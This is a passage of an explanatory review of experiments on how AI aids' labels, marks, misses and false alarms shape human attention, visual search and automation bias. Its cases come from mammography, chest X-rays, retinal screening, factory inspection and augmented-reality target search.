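The second experiment added the labels. The researchers recruited 51 students and excluded two whose flicker judgements were no better than guessing. The letter A or B in the middle of the screen gave the supposed AI's classification of both shapes. The letter could be right for both, wrong for both, or right for one and wrong for the other. The shapes flickered just under two seconds after they appeared. Participants said which had flickered first, then had three seconds per shape to say whether its label was correct.

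When one label was right and the other wrong, the wrongly labelled shape got a 0.50 share of attention, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. So wrong labels drew no extra attention to the shapes. The interval is narrow and the researchers had planned the study to detect a share of about 0.60, so the result isn't just due to having too few participants. Some participants could still have attended more to the wrongly labelled shape and others less, giving an average of 0.50, but Peters and colleagues think the small individual differences were mostly measurement error. Even participants who said afterwards that they had focused on shapes whose labels they were unsure about gave the wrongly labelled shape a share of only 0.51.

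Average capacity was 112 Hz when both labels were correct, 107 Hz when one was wrong and 106 Hz when both were. The evidence for a drop is weaker than the abstract's unqualified claim that wrong labels reduce capacity. The drop from two correct labels to two wrong ones was 6 Hz, with an interval from −2.1 to 14 Hz. The interval includes zero, but most of it is above zero, so a small drop is still more likely than none. The researchers had decided to disregard any drop smaller than 5 Hz, and they found that the true drop was only 1.49 times as likely to be larger than that as not. That is about a 60% chance, which they call "anecdotal evidence".

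By the formula, the drop amounts to between one and two extra mistakes per person over the 232 trials in which one shape actually flickered first. Such a small change is hard to measure when people make few mistakes, because each mistake then has a large effect on the estimate. Banh and Scharlau (2025), in *Intra-individual variability in TVA attentional capacity and weight distribution*, found that estimates of capacity become less certain as capacity rises. Peters and colleagues had planned for capacities of 50 to 60 Hz and a difference of 10 Hz, but their participants had about twice that capacity and a smaller difference.

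If the drop is real, it could mean that participants had noticed the error and were preparing to reject the label. Banh and colleagues found a similar drop in an online experiment with the same flicker method, in which 42 people heard which colour to judge. Capacity was 53.8 Hz after instructions such as "now red" and 44.5 Hz after instructions such as "not green". They attribute the difference to the effort of processing the negation, and rejecting a label may take a similar effort. But in the Paderborn experiment, participants whose capacity dropped more were no better or worse at judging the labels (the correlation was 0.04), so the drop can't yet be used as a sign of healthy distrust.

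### How far the result applies to real aids

The labels were quite unlike the advice of a useful aid. Exactly half of them were wrong over the whole experiment, and with only two types of shape, they were no more accurate than a coin toss. The letter also stayed the same for 30 trials at a time, so participants could ignore the AI and just judge whether each shape was, for example, an A. A mistake by an aid that is nearly always right would be more surprising and might attract more attention.

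Participants also knew that no AI had produced the labels. The researchers asked them to imagine one, because many students in their pool had already been in experiments with fake AI advice and would have been hard to fool again. Peters and colleagues argue that this knowledge affects attention less than trust, since a person can notice a wrong label whoever produced it. That is reasonable for a simple mismatch between a letter and a shape, but it may not hold for a doctor who relies on a particular system. The participants were also a selected group, because only students who had sorted at least 80% of the shapes correctly in a practice round could take part.

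In his dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2025) also raises the possibility that participants treated the flicker judgement and the label judgement as separate tasks. If they did, there would be little reason to expect the labels to affect their attention to the flickers. He points out that researchers mostly use the method to study simple visual changes, such as making an object stand out more, and it may work less well for studying the effect of a label's correctness.

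The method can detect effects of meaning, though. In the experiment by Banh and colleagues, hearing "now red" raised the red shape's share to 0.576, while "not green" left it at 0.504. But those instructions told people which flicker to report on, so they were directly relevant to the flicker task, unlike the Paderborn labels.

Attention may also depend more on an aid's general reliability than on whether a particular answer is wrong. In a conference abstract, *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention*, Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) measured a brain signal that is stronger when people pay more attention to a target. Participants either reported the orientation of a line themselves or checked the answer of an algorithm presented as AI. The signal was strongest when participants worked alone, weaker with an unreliable algorithm, and weakest with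 a highly reliable one. This comparison concerns the aid's overall accuracy, so it is compatible with the Paderborn finding that single wrong labels drew no extra attention.

### Why people could still look longer later

The flicker method measures how people divide their attention at a particular moment, while dwell time is the total time they spend looking at an object during a decision. Suppose someone looks at each of two labelled objects for 1 second, then spends another second confirming the correct label and 1.5 seconds rejecting the wrong one. The wrongly labelled object receives 2.5 seconds of dwell time and the other receives 2, but a flicker during the first two seconds would give a w of 0.5 because the person was dividing their attention equally then.

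In Paderborn, the flickers came before participants had to judge the labels, whereas the intensive-care physicians who looked more at unsafe recommendations had time to read and discuss them. Participants in Paderborn also had a good reason to divide their attention equally while waiting for the flickers, because either shape could flicker first and, according to the formula, favouring one would have made their judgements slightly less accurate overall. The best performers earned a €20 bonus.

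In a quarter of the trials, participants could postpone their verdict on a label and see the shape again later, but only 12 ever did, about ten times each out of 420 opportunities. Peters thinks the extra option may have been too much in an experiment that was already long and complicated. The researchers did not track eye movements, so it is unknown whether participants looked longer at the wrongly labelled shapes while deciding. Peters suggests also recording gaze, or asking for the verdict on the label before the flicker judgement.

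## What happens to the search when the aid misses something?

When an aid misses something, people have no mark to check, as they would if they doubted a wrong label. Most of the evidence on whether they keep searching anyway comes from radiology.

### Why people stop searching

According to Brunyé and colleagues, nobody knows exactly how a doctor decides to stop searching an image, but the decision depends partly on how often there is something to find. In one experiment they describe, people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 70% when only 1% did. Doctors also missed more disease when another team slipped test cases into their ordinary workload, where under 1% of cases showed disease, than in a laboratory session where half did.

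An aid that catches most cancers makes cancer rarer among the mammograms it leaves unmarked. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, supposes in a comment to Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have cancer, or 40 in 10,000. If an aid marked 36 of those 40 cancers and also marked something harmless in a fifth of the healthy women, it would leave 4 women with cancer and 7,968 without cancer unmarked. Cancer would then affect about one in 2,000 unmarked women, compared with one in 250 overall. A reader who searches unmarked mammograms more briefly is responding to a real difference in risk, but the better the aid is, the rarer its misses become, and people are bad at finding rare things.

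A reader can miss an abnormality by ending the search early, or by seeing it and not reporting it. Radiologists have long worried about "satisfaction of search", in which a reader finds one abnormality, feels finished and overlooks a second. Brunyé and colleagues describe later work in which finding one lung nodule changed how willing people were to report others but did not stop them from detecting them. A missing mark could also affect reporting if the reader sees a suspicious spot, notices that the aid has not marked it, and decides not to report it.

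Kundel and Nodine's three kinds of error help separate these possibilities. When the aid misses a tumour, the reader might stop searching before reaching it (a search error), look at it for less than 600 milliseconds and move on (a recognition error), or look at it for longer and dismiss it (a decision error). In the last case, an eye tracker might record just as much looking as before. A follow-up to their study found that fixations longer than 300 milliseconds made decisions more accurate but did not improve recognition.

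### Ten readers and sixty mammograms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper in *Radiology*, calls the work a pilot study. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then six weeks later read the same 60 with a commercial AI system made by Lunit. The system gives each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100, and the display marked every region that scored 10 or more.

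The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something in 14 healthy women. It correctly marked the cancer in 26 cases and marked nothing in the other six, where there was no cancer. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established who had cancer.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly clears.

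| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers that the AI missed** | | |
| Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Fixation rate | 0.47 per second | 0.44 per second |
| **Healthy women with an AI mark** | | |
| Specificity | 21% | 39% |
| Fixation duration | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The percentages are based on only 14 cases of each kind. The typical reader caught 10 of the 14 missed cancers when reading alone and five or six with the AI. For the false alarms, the typical reader cleared three of the 14 women when reading alone and five or six with the AI.

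The drop in cancers detected is hard to attribute to chance, even with only ten readers. AuntMinnie reports a p value of 0.002, the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. If the test compared the readers' scores, 0.002 is the lowest two-sided value possible with ten readers, and it would mean that every reader did worse with the AI.

The evidence on gaze is weaker. The p value for fixation rate is 0.03. For fixation duration, AuntMinnie reports 0.001, which is lower than a two-sided comparison of ten people can produce, so the test probably compared individual cases or readings. If it treated 140 readings by ten people as independent, the difference looks more certain than it is.

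The news reports also get the fixation durations wrong. AuntMinnie reports shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, agrees with the abstract but misprints the durations as 54 and 56 seconds. The abstract is almost certainly right, because Hall quotes the researchers describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks.

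### What counted as a fixation?

A rate of 0.47 fixations per second is strangely low, since people normally move their eyes about three times a second. The abstract does not define a fixation. If the rate and duration are roughly typical of all the cases, multiplying them (0.47 × 0.56) suggests that fixations filled only about a quarter of the viewing time, though the readers must have been looking at something for the rest of it.

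The researchers may have counted only long pauses or only fixations in certain regions, or the tracker may have lost the readers' eyes for much of the time. AuntMinnie's description, that the cameras recorded "maintained gaze over specific image areas", would fit either long pauses or selected regions. If the researchers counted only fixations on the cancers, the lower rate means that readers looked at the tumours less often, but if the count covered the whole mammogram, it could mean that they looked less often at healthy tissue.

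The same number of fixations spread over a reading about 7% longer would also produce this drop in rate. Hall quotes the researchers as inferring "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" when the AI missed the cancer. Supporting that inference would require the number of fixations or the reading times for those 14 cases, and the abstract gives neither.

### Can the change in gaze explain the missed cancers?

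Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism: people searched less when the output on the screen was reassuring.

But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while the typical reader lost nearly half of the cancers that they had caught alone. A rough model shows how far apart those two figures are. Suppose that each fixation has the same small chance, q, of revealing the cancer. The chance of finding it within n fixations is then

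P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If readers can find 71% of the cancers with a given number of fixations, they would still find 69% with 6% fewer. They would have to make about 60% fewer fixations for the figure to fall to 39%.

In a real search, though, some fixations matter more than others. At 0.47 per second, a reader makes about 12 counted fixations in 25 seconds, and at 0.44 about 11. If the lost fixation is usually the one that would have landed on the tumour, this small drop could lead readers to miss many cancers. An average over the whole image can't show whether this happens. Sorting the cancers that readers missed with the AI into search, recognition and decision errors, and comparing these with the same readers' errors without it, would help. More search errors with the AI would support Pesapane's account.

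The other possible explanation is a change in judgement. The invented aid marks nothing in 10% of women with cancer and in 80% of women without it. Suppose a reader finds a shadow and puts the chance of cancer at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. A missing mark is eight times as likely if the woman doesn't have cancer, so the odds fall to 3 to 56, a chance of about 5%. Few readers would do the sums, but the intuition is natural. A reader who reasons this way might look at the shadow for exactly as long with the aid as without it, but recall the woman for more tests when reading alone and clear her when using the aid.

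This reasoning is sound if the aid is that good and its mistakes are unrelated to the reader's. It was wrong in Taib's test set, where the AI left 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) and six of the 20 healthy women (30%) unmarked, so the absence of a mark was slightly more common among women with cancer. The readers had no obvious way of knowing this in advance.

Judgement seems to me... the more economical explanation, because the readers recalled fewer women of both kinds.

 

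Reading alone, the typical reader recalled 10 of the 14 women whose cancer the AI missed and 11 of the 14 healthy women it marked. With the AI, the typical reader recalled only five or six of the women with cancer and eight or nine of the healthy women. Both drops would be expected if readers had simply become less willing to recall anyone.

Low scores could explain why marking a healthy woman's mammogram would make readers less likely to recall her. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10, on a scale that runs to 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, and two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. A mark in one place could also have reassured them about a shadow somewhere else.

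### The order of the readings and the choice of cases

All ten readers did the unaided round first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could look like an effect of the AI. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, because remembering a case should help a reader catch the cancer again. A change in caution is more plausible, since readers who felt they had recalled too many women in the first round might have recalled fewer in the second, even without the AI. Having half the readers start with the AI would have guarded against this.

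Some evidence goes against a general change in how the readers looked. Taib and colleagues, as Hall quotes them, found that correct AI suggestions did not alter fixation behaviour. If the readers had just become quicker or lazier by the second round, their gaze should have changed on those cases too. But only six of the cases were healthy women without a mark, too few to reveal a small change. In the 26 cases with a correctly marked cancer, the mark may have attracted extra looks that hid such a change.

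Comparing each case with itself was a good choice, because fixations vary with the image's difficulty. Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, recorded 20 people reading 60 mammograms. Average fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both radiologists and an AI model, and longest on cases difficult for both. Cases that only the radiologists found difficult drew longer fixations than cases that only the AI did.

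The case mix limits how far the results apply to ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases. A study with ten readers needs many AI errors to measure their effect. But the fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the AI misses, so it doesn't show how many cancers a screening programme would miss overall. The AI might find enough others to make up for them. The fall could also be larger in practice, since readers who see the AI get hundreds of cases right have more reason to rely on it. According to Hall, the readers in this study had little experience of using AI.

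Readers don't always defer to an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a setup in which two readers assess each mammogram in turn and an AI can replace the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. However, the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers and caught about as many cancers. Much of the advantage could therefore come from second readers dismissing false alarms, and they could still have trouble spotting cancers the AI missed.

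Taib and colleagues recommend setting an AI's threshold to keep misses low, arguing that readers can dismiss false marks. Their results give only modest support for that argument, because the typical reader using the AI still recalled most of the healthy women it had marked. A lower threshold would also put more marks on the screen. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, though mammograms with that many marks may simply be more complicated. The researchers themselves warn against increasing the number of marks.

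### How much of the image do people search?

Coverage comes closer than fixation rate to showing which parts of an image people skipped. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) measured it as the percentage of the breast within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of any fixation. Radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without an AI that scores suspicious regions.

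With the AI, the radiologists looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* gives the example of a healthy 72-year-old woman. One radiologist covered 12.3% of her breast without AI and 9.2% with it, and both times correctly decided not to recall her.

The radiologists also became better at telling women with cancer from women without it, so searching less of the image did not harm their performance overall. Both coverage figures in the example are low, and an experienced reader can probably dismiss much of the normal tissue without looking directly at it. The danger is in cases where the AI has marked the wrong region or none at all. Performance on those cases can get worse even if the average over all 150 mammograms improves.

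Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on coverage in a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (CAD is computer-aided detection). Three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew the boxes marking suspected lesions or took them from the dataset's annotations, but told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Of the 120 lesions, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box, and for the other 12 the only box was in the wrong place.

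When the boxes were shown, the radiologists reached the correctly boxed lesions 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at them for 1.3 seconds longer. They then kept searching, spending 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and looking at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues call this a "find fast, verify thoroughly" pattern.

The order of the sessions complicates the comparison. These radiologists read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, the reverse of Taib's order. People looked less in the second session of both studies, so familiarity with the task could have contributed to the longer search with boxes here and to less looking with AI in Taib's study.

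Matsumoto and colleagues' main gaze analysis covered only correctly boxed lesions, so it does not show whether a missing box shortened the search. Their accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives the number of lesions, out of 12, that each radiologist found. The figures for misplaced boxes are each radiologist's total minus the other groups.

| | No box, aid on | No box, aid off | Box elsewhere, aid on | Box elsewhere, aid off |
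|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Radiologist 2 accounts for the entire loss. With the aid on, they found 95 of the 96 correctly boxed lesions, 2 of the 12 with no box and none of the 12 with a box in the wrong place. The other two radiologists did about as well as they had without the aid, or slightly better. Averaging the three radiologists' results would give a moderate effect that none of them showed.

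Radiologist 2's overall sensitivity was almost the same with the boxes (81%) as without them (79%). The boxes changed which lesions this radiologist found much more than how many. The overall figure alone would not have shown a problem.

Radiologist 2 was also the quickest reader, taking a median of 5.2 seconds on the correctly boxed lesions with the boxes, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 seconds for the other two. But Radiologist 2 was even quicker without boxes, at 4.4 seconds, and still found eight of the 12 lesions in each group. So a short search does not by itself explain the misses. Either the boxes redirected the search or they changed what this radiologist was prepared to report, but one person and 24 lesions are too few to tell which.

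### When every image is green

The largest reported change in viewing time comes from a hospital rather than a laboratory. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (*If I Had All the Time in the World*, 2023) interviewed seven ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark and watched three of them work for about four hours each. The ophthalmologists were screening people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. An AI system marked bleeding and small bulges in the blood vessels, and gave each image a green, yellow or red border based on how many of these it detected.

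When all of a patient's images were green, the ophthalmologists spent about 5 seconds on each image instead of about 15. One of them said that "you can be pretty sure that nothing is there" when every image is green. Another said that the system was not good enough for him to ignore green images, but that he still went through them quickly when all of them were green.

These are rough figures from observation, without eye tracking or a comparison with the same images shown without borders. Healthy retinas probably take less time to read anyway, since there is nothing to examine closely, so the AI may account for only part of the difference. Given the interviews, though, it very likely accounts for some. A green border also reassures more explicitly than the absence of a mark on a mammogram, so it could have a stronger effect.

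Bach and colleagues did not measure how many abnormalities the ophthalmologists missed, either. One ophthalmologist recalled a large tumour in an image that the system had labelled green. The system's makers had not designed it to detect tumours, so this was not a malfunction. But the ophthalmologists were also looking for conditions outside the system's range, and when they hurried through a set of green images, they had less time to notice those as well.

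## What happens when the aid marks the wrong thing?

When a luggage screener checks the box drawn by the aid and finds only a harmless item, the aid may have raised a false alarm on a safe bag or marked the wrong place in a bag that contains a real target. The screener can't tell which without searching the rest of the bag, which they may not have done yet.

### How a mark changes a search

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model of search that psychologists have tested for about 50 years. People inspect objects one at a time and stop when they find the target, on average about halfway through. If there are n objects, each takes T seconds to inspect and reject, and confirming the target and responding takes a seconds, then

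search time = a + nT/2

A bright box or arrow draws attention straight to one place, so the person inspects the object there first. If the mark is right, the search takes only a + T. In Warden and colleagues' study, participants searched among 48 objects and needed about 0.4 seconds for each, so by this model a correct mark saves about nine seconds.

If the mark is wrong, the person can reject the marked object in 0.4 seconds but then has to decide whether to search the other 47 objects. Extending the model to that decision gives the times below, which exclude *a*.

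| | Stop after checking the mark | Search the other objects too |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Right answer after 0.4 s | Right answer after 19 s |
| Misplaced mark | Target missed after 0.4 s | Target found after about 10 s |

The extra 19 seconds people spend after a false alarm only gain them certainty, but if they stop early after a misplaced mark, they miss the target. They can't know which error the aid has made until they have done the search they are tempted to skip.

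The model is crude, since people also notice things at the edge of their view and sometimes look straight at a target without recognizing it. But it shows why a wrong mark can shorten a search even when the person checks the mark and correctly rejects it.

### Faulty bars in a chocolate factory

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this with eye tracking. Participants had five seconds to inspect each photograph of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and decide whether one bar was faulty. Before each photograph, a message gave a supposed AI's verdict that the chocolate was faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the suspected fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

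The researchers wrote all the verdicts and placed all the boxes themselves, so they could use the same kinds of error with and without boxes. When a box was misplaced, the verdict "faulty" was correct, but the box surrounded an intact bar at least a few bars away from the real fault. In the matching trials without boxes, participants saw the correct verdict and had to find the fault themselves.

The table gives the results of the second of two experiments, which had 30 participants and used only small fractures, the hardest type of fault to see.

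| | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm (no fault anywhere)** | | |
| Time looking at the rest of the mould | 3.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Time to answer | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Wrong answers | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| **Misplaced box (fault elsewhere)** | | |
| Time looking at the rest of the mould | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Time to answer | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Trials in which they fixated the fault | 74.9% | 53.6% |
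| Faults detected | 70.7% | 45.9% |

The boxes cut the time participants spent looking at the rest of the mould by 46% for false alarms and 38% for misplaced boxes. This helped with false alarms, because participants answered a second sooner and made no more mistakes (the small drop in mistakes was not significant). When the box was misplaced, looking less at the rest of the mould meant they missed more than half of the faults.

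This would not have been apparent from response times alone, because participants answered about as quickly with a misplaced box as without one. With the misplaced box, though, they spent part of that time looking at an intact bar. They had about two seconds left on average when they answered, so the time limit doesn't explain why they stopped.

Participants seem to have missed most of the faults because they didn't look at them. Without boxes, they detected 94% as many faults as they fixated. If that ratio had stayed the same with misplaced boxes, the drop in fixations alone would have lowered detection from 70.7% to about 51%, accounting for roughly four-fifths of the actual fall. This is an estimate, because participants could also answer "faulty" without fixating the fault. Still, the link between not looking and missing is much clearer here than in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues,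 where the fixation rate hardly changed.

The first experiment had the same pattern with smaller effects. It used six kinds of fault, some of which were very easy to see, such as air bubbles and nuts. Faults that stand out can attract attention even when someone is barely searching. Misplaced boxes raised the share of missed faults from 17.2% to 27.4% and lowered the share of trials in which participants fixated the fault from 85.8% to 75.5%.

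### What an empty box should tell people

The participants who missed these faults had checked the aid's evidence, found it wrong and concluded that the chocolate was fine. That conclusion doesn't follow, because when the box was empty there was still a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere. In each block of 150 trials, the aid judged the mould faulty 100 times. With boxes on, 70 of those moulds had a fault inside the box, 15 had a fault elsewhere and 15 had no fault.

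A fault was less likely after an "okay" verdict than after an empty box, as only 15 of the 50 moulds marked "okay" (30%) had one. Participants should therefore have searched more thoroughly after an empty box. But on moulds without a fault, they took 3.1 seconds to answer after an empty box and 3.5 seconds after an "okay" verdict, and they spent some of the 3.1 seconds looking at the box itself.

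The researchers did not tell participants these proportions, so they could not have done the sum exactly. Müller and colleagues compare the situation to an AI that correctly identifies a dog in a picture but highlights the grass. Nobody would conclude that there was no dog. However, people can check for a dog at a glance, while finding a small fracture among 81 bars takes several seconds. Participants may not have realized that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation, or they may have decided that searching everywhere was too much work.

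Whether this counts as automation bias is debatable. Someone who blindly followed the verdict would have got every misplaced-box trial right. The people who made errors rejected a correct recommendation, so in that sense they relied on the aid too little. But they also used the box to choose where to look, and gave up when they found nothing there. Müller and colleagues see little evidence of overreliance in their results. That is fair if overreliance means accepting the verdict, but less convincing if it also includes following the aid on where to search.

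A misplaced box was not clearly worse than a wrong "okay" verdict with no box. When boxes were available, participants missed 54.1% of faults with a misplaced box and 50.9% after a wrong "okay" verdict. When boxes were not available, they missed 29.3% of faults after a correct "faulty" verdict and 43.1% after a wrong "okay" verdict, so the correct verdict was useful on its own, but a misplaced box wiped out that benefit.

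The boxes were still worth having overall. Across all trials of the second experiment, they reduced errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and saved more than a second per mould. On average, correct boxes helped participants find about 22 more faults per block, and misplaced boxes made them miss about four more. But the boxes might not be worth using to look for rare but dangerous faults, since those might be the faults for which the boxes tend to be misplaced.

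Participants also varied a lot in how long they searched after a misplaced box. Most checked at least one other part of the mould before answering, and only a few hardly searched at all. The average was therefore lower because many people searched somewhat less, not because one group skipped the search while the rest searched properly.

### When the marked object looks like the target

False alarms did little harm in the chocolate experiments because participants could easily tell that the marked bar was intact. The photographs contained no harmless blemishes that looked like faults. In a mammogram or an X-ray of a bag, the software often marks something because it resembles a target, and a quick check may not show whether it is one.

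Warden and colleagues tested such lookalikes. Their 56 participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which displays computer graphics over a view of the real room, and searched for objects made from toy building blocks. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds before each search. The headset then helped by pointing an arrow at the object, showing its location on a small map, or keeping a picture of the target in view. Participants also did some searches without help.

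For half the participants, the help was wrong in 17% of trials. These errors were false alarms, in which the target was not in the room and the arrow or map indicated a similar object that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a blue block that stood for "not present".

People were fastest and most accurate with the arrow when it was right, but it also did the most harm when it was wrong. Accuracy was 89% with a correct arrow and 13% with a wrong one. The map had almost the same effect. Accuracy fell from 80% with a correct picture to 43% with a wrong one. (The paper also gives 57% for this last figure, which looks like the error rate.)

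People took an average of 41 seconds when they avoided the arrow's error and 11 seconds when they chose the lookalike. Warden and colleagues take the short times to mean that people mostly followed the arrow blindly. This is plausible, but each participant saw only two wrong arrows, so the 41-second average comes from about seven trials. The people who avoided the error also had a reason to take longer even if they spotted it immediately, because they could only be sure the object was missing by searching the whole room.

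Faulty memory may also explain some of the errors. People who followed the arrow had to compare the object with a picture they had last seen several seconds earlier, while those with the permanent picture could compare the two directly. Some may have inspected the lookalike carefully but misremembered the target. Separating this from blind following would require knowing how often people without help chose the lookalike, but the paper gives only their accuracy over all unaided trials, about 65%. It would also have helped to know how long people looked at the lookalike, but the researchers did not analyse this, although the headset used gaze to select objects.

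Their result fits earlier work. They describe a 2001 study by Yeh and Wickens in which an aid that was 85% reliable pointed out possible enemy targets to soldiers. An arrow in a headset helped more than a hand-held display when it was correct, and did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. Cues in the headset also made people less likely to detect other important threats that had no cue. Researchers use the term attentional tunnelling for attending to one place at the expense of the rest of the scene.

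### Soldiers and wrongly marked civilians

A later experiment with soldiers found little sign of tunnelling. Gardony and colleagues (2022) recruited 41 male soldiers and analysed data from 40 of them in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*. The participants guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality while another soldier walked towards them. They judged from his camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy, and pressed one button to let him pass or another to shoot. Some uniforms were an almost even blend of the friendly and enemy patterns.

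The participants did the task without an aid, with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, and with a soft yellow glow around him. The aid also marked about a third of the civilians walking nearby. Three or four wrongly marked civilians were usually in view at once, so most of the marks were false. The researchers warned participants about this and asked them to ignore the civilians.

As a secondary task, participants reported any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In half of the trials, the civilian could appear only while the participant was looking at the approaching soldier. This makes the task a reasonable test of tunnelling, since participants could not succeed just by watching the windows.

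- Glance latency, the time until they first looked at the soldier, did not differ significantly between having an aid and having none. It varied mainly with the camouflage, from 0.68 seconds for the clearest patterns to 0.86 for the most ambiguous.
- Accuracy in telling friend from enemy showed no overall effect of the aid. Participants let the soldier come slightly closer with the box than without an aid (25 metres compared with 27.7), which amounts to less than a second of walking.
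- Dwell time went mostly to the soldier, who received 55% of it, while the windows got 21%, the surroundings 13% and the civilians 11%. The glow increased the share that went to the surroundings.
- Detection of the civilian in the window was 87.5% overall, with no clear effect of the aid. With the glow, participants detected 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the soldier, compared with 90% of the others.

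The experiment doesn't show that wrong marks are harmless when people know to ignore them. The 11% for civilians combines marked and unmarked ones, so we can't tell whether the marks attracted attention. Looks at marked civilians could have increased while looks at unmarked ones decreased.

The marks could also do little to help or mislead participants. The soldier came from one of only four places and walked down a central corridor that the civilians stayed out of, so participants hardly needed a mark to find him. The aid also always marked the soldier, so no one had to find him unmarked while the aid pointed elsewhere. The marks did not indicate whether he was an enemy, so it is not surprising that accuracy stayed the same.

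The secondary task was easy for similar reasons. The civilian kept moving, could appear in only four windows and did appear in about 80% of trials. When participants never looked directly at the civilian, they still reported him or her 72% of the time, which is a good example of covert attention. An unexpected and motionless target would be a harder test, as Gardony and colleagues partly acknowledge.

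Participants rated their frustration at 45 with the glow and 36 without an aid, and several reported eye discomfort. The researchers had made the glow grainy to imitate current headsets, and this may have made it flicker. That could explain why participants looked more at the surroundings with the glow. If so, the change in where they looked had little to do with whether they trusted the marks.

### Are false marks worse than missing ones?

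False marks did more damage than missing ones in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018). The 140 participants, who were students and online workers, clicked on tanks in computer-generated pictures of grassland. An aid placed tank icons above the objects it detected. Its errors were misses for one group, leaving some tanks without an icon, and false alarms for the other, putting tank icons above some houses. The aid's reliability ranged from 25% to 100%, and everyone also searched some pictures without it.

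The aid's false alarms made people worse at finding tanks than they were without the aid, even when there were fairly few of them, but its misses never did. Overall, people whose aid was prone to false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose aid was prone to misses, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Both problems were worse for distant objects.

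People searched longer as the aid missed more tanks, and for less time as it wrongly marked more houses. Monfort and colleagues suggest that people made up for missing icons with extra effort but gave up when there were too many false ones. The group with missing icons also reported feeling more drained, which fits this explanation. Trust was similar in the two groups, so people may not have noticed how much the false icons were hurting their performance.

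The design makes the comparison less fair than it looks, though. Each level of reliability had nine pictures with a total of 36 "targets", and in the false-alarm group the wrongly marked houses counted towards the 36. At 25% reliability, that group had only nine tanks to find, while the other group had 36. People with one tank per picture have less to click on than people with four, so they would finish sooner even if they searched just as carefully. Earlier research on visual search also found that rare targets are easier to miss, which could account for some of the missed tanks.

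It is also odd that they missed those tanks, because every tank in the false-alarm group had an icon, and clicking on everything with an icon would have found them all. People probably stopped taking correct icons seriously or didn't look closely enough to tell a distant tank from a house. The false icons can't have drawn them away from unmarked tanks, as a misplaced box does, because there were none.

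Neither of the two errors is always worse than the other. One false box on a chocolate mould takes a moment to dismiss, and dismissing it can save time. With a picture full of false icons, people have to make many such checks, some on objects too small to identify. Among mammography readers, false marks were associated with more correct decisions about healthy women. The harm depends on how many marks there are, how easily people can check them and whether there is a target elsewhere.

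### Compliance, and reliance on silence

The kind of error an aid usually makes also affects how people respond when it is right. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when the aid gives a signal, from reliance, the tendency not to act as long as the aid is silent. Reliance usually means acting on any recommendation, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the narrow sense used in this research. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it goes off are complying, and people who stay because it hasn't gone off are relying on its silence.

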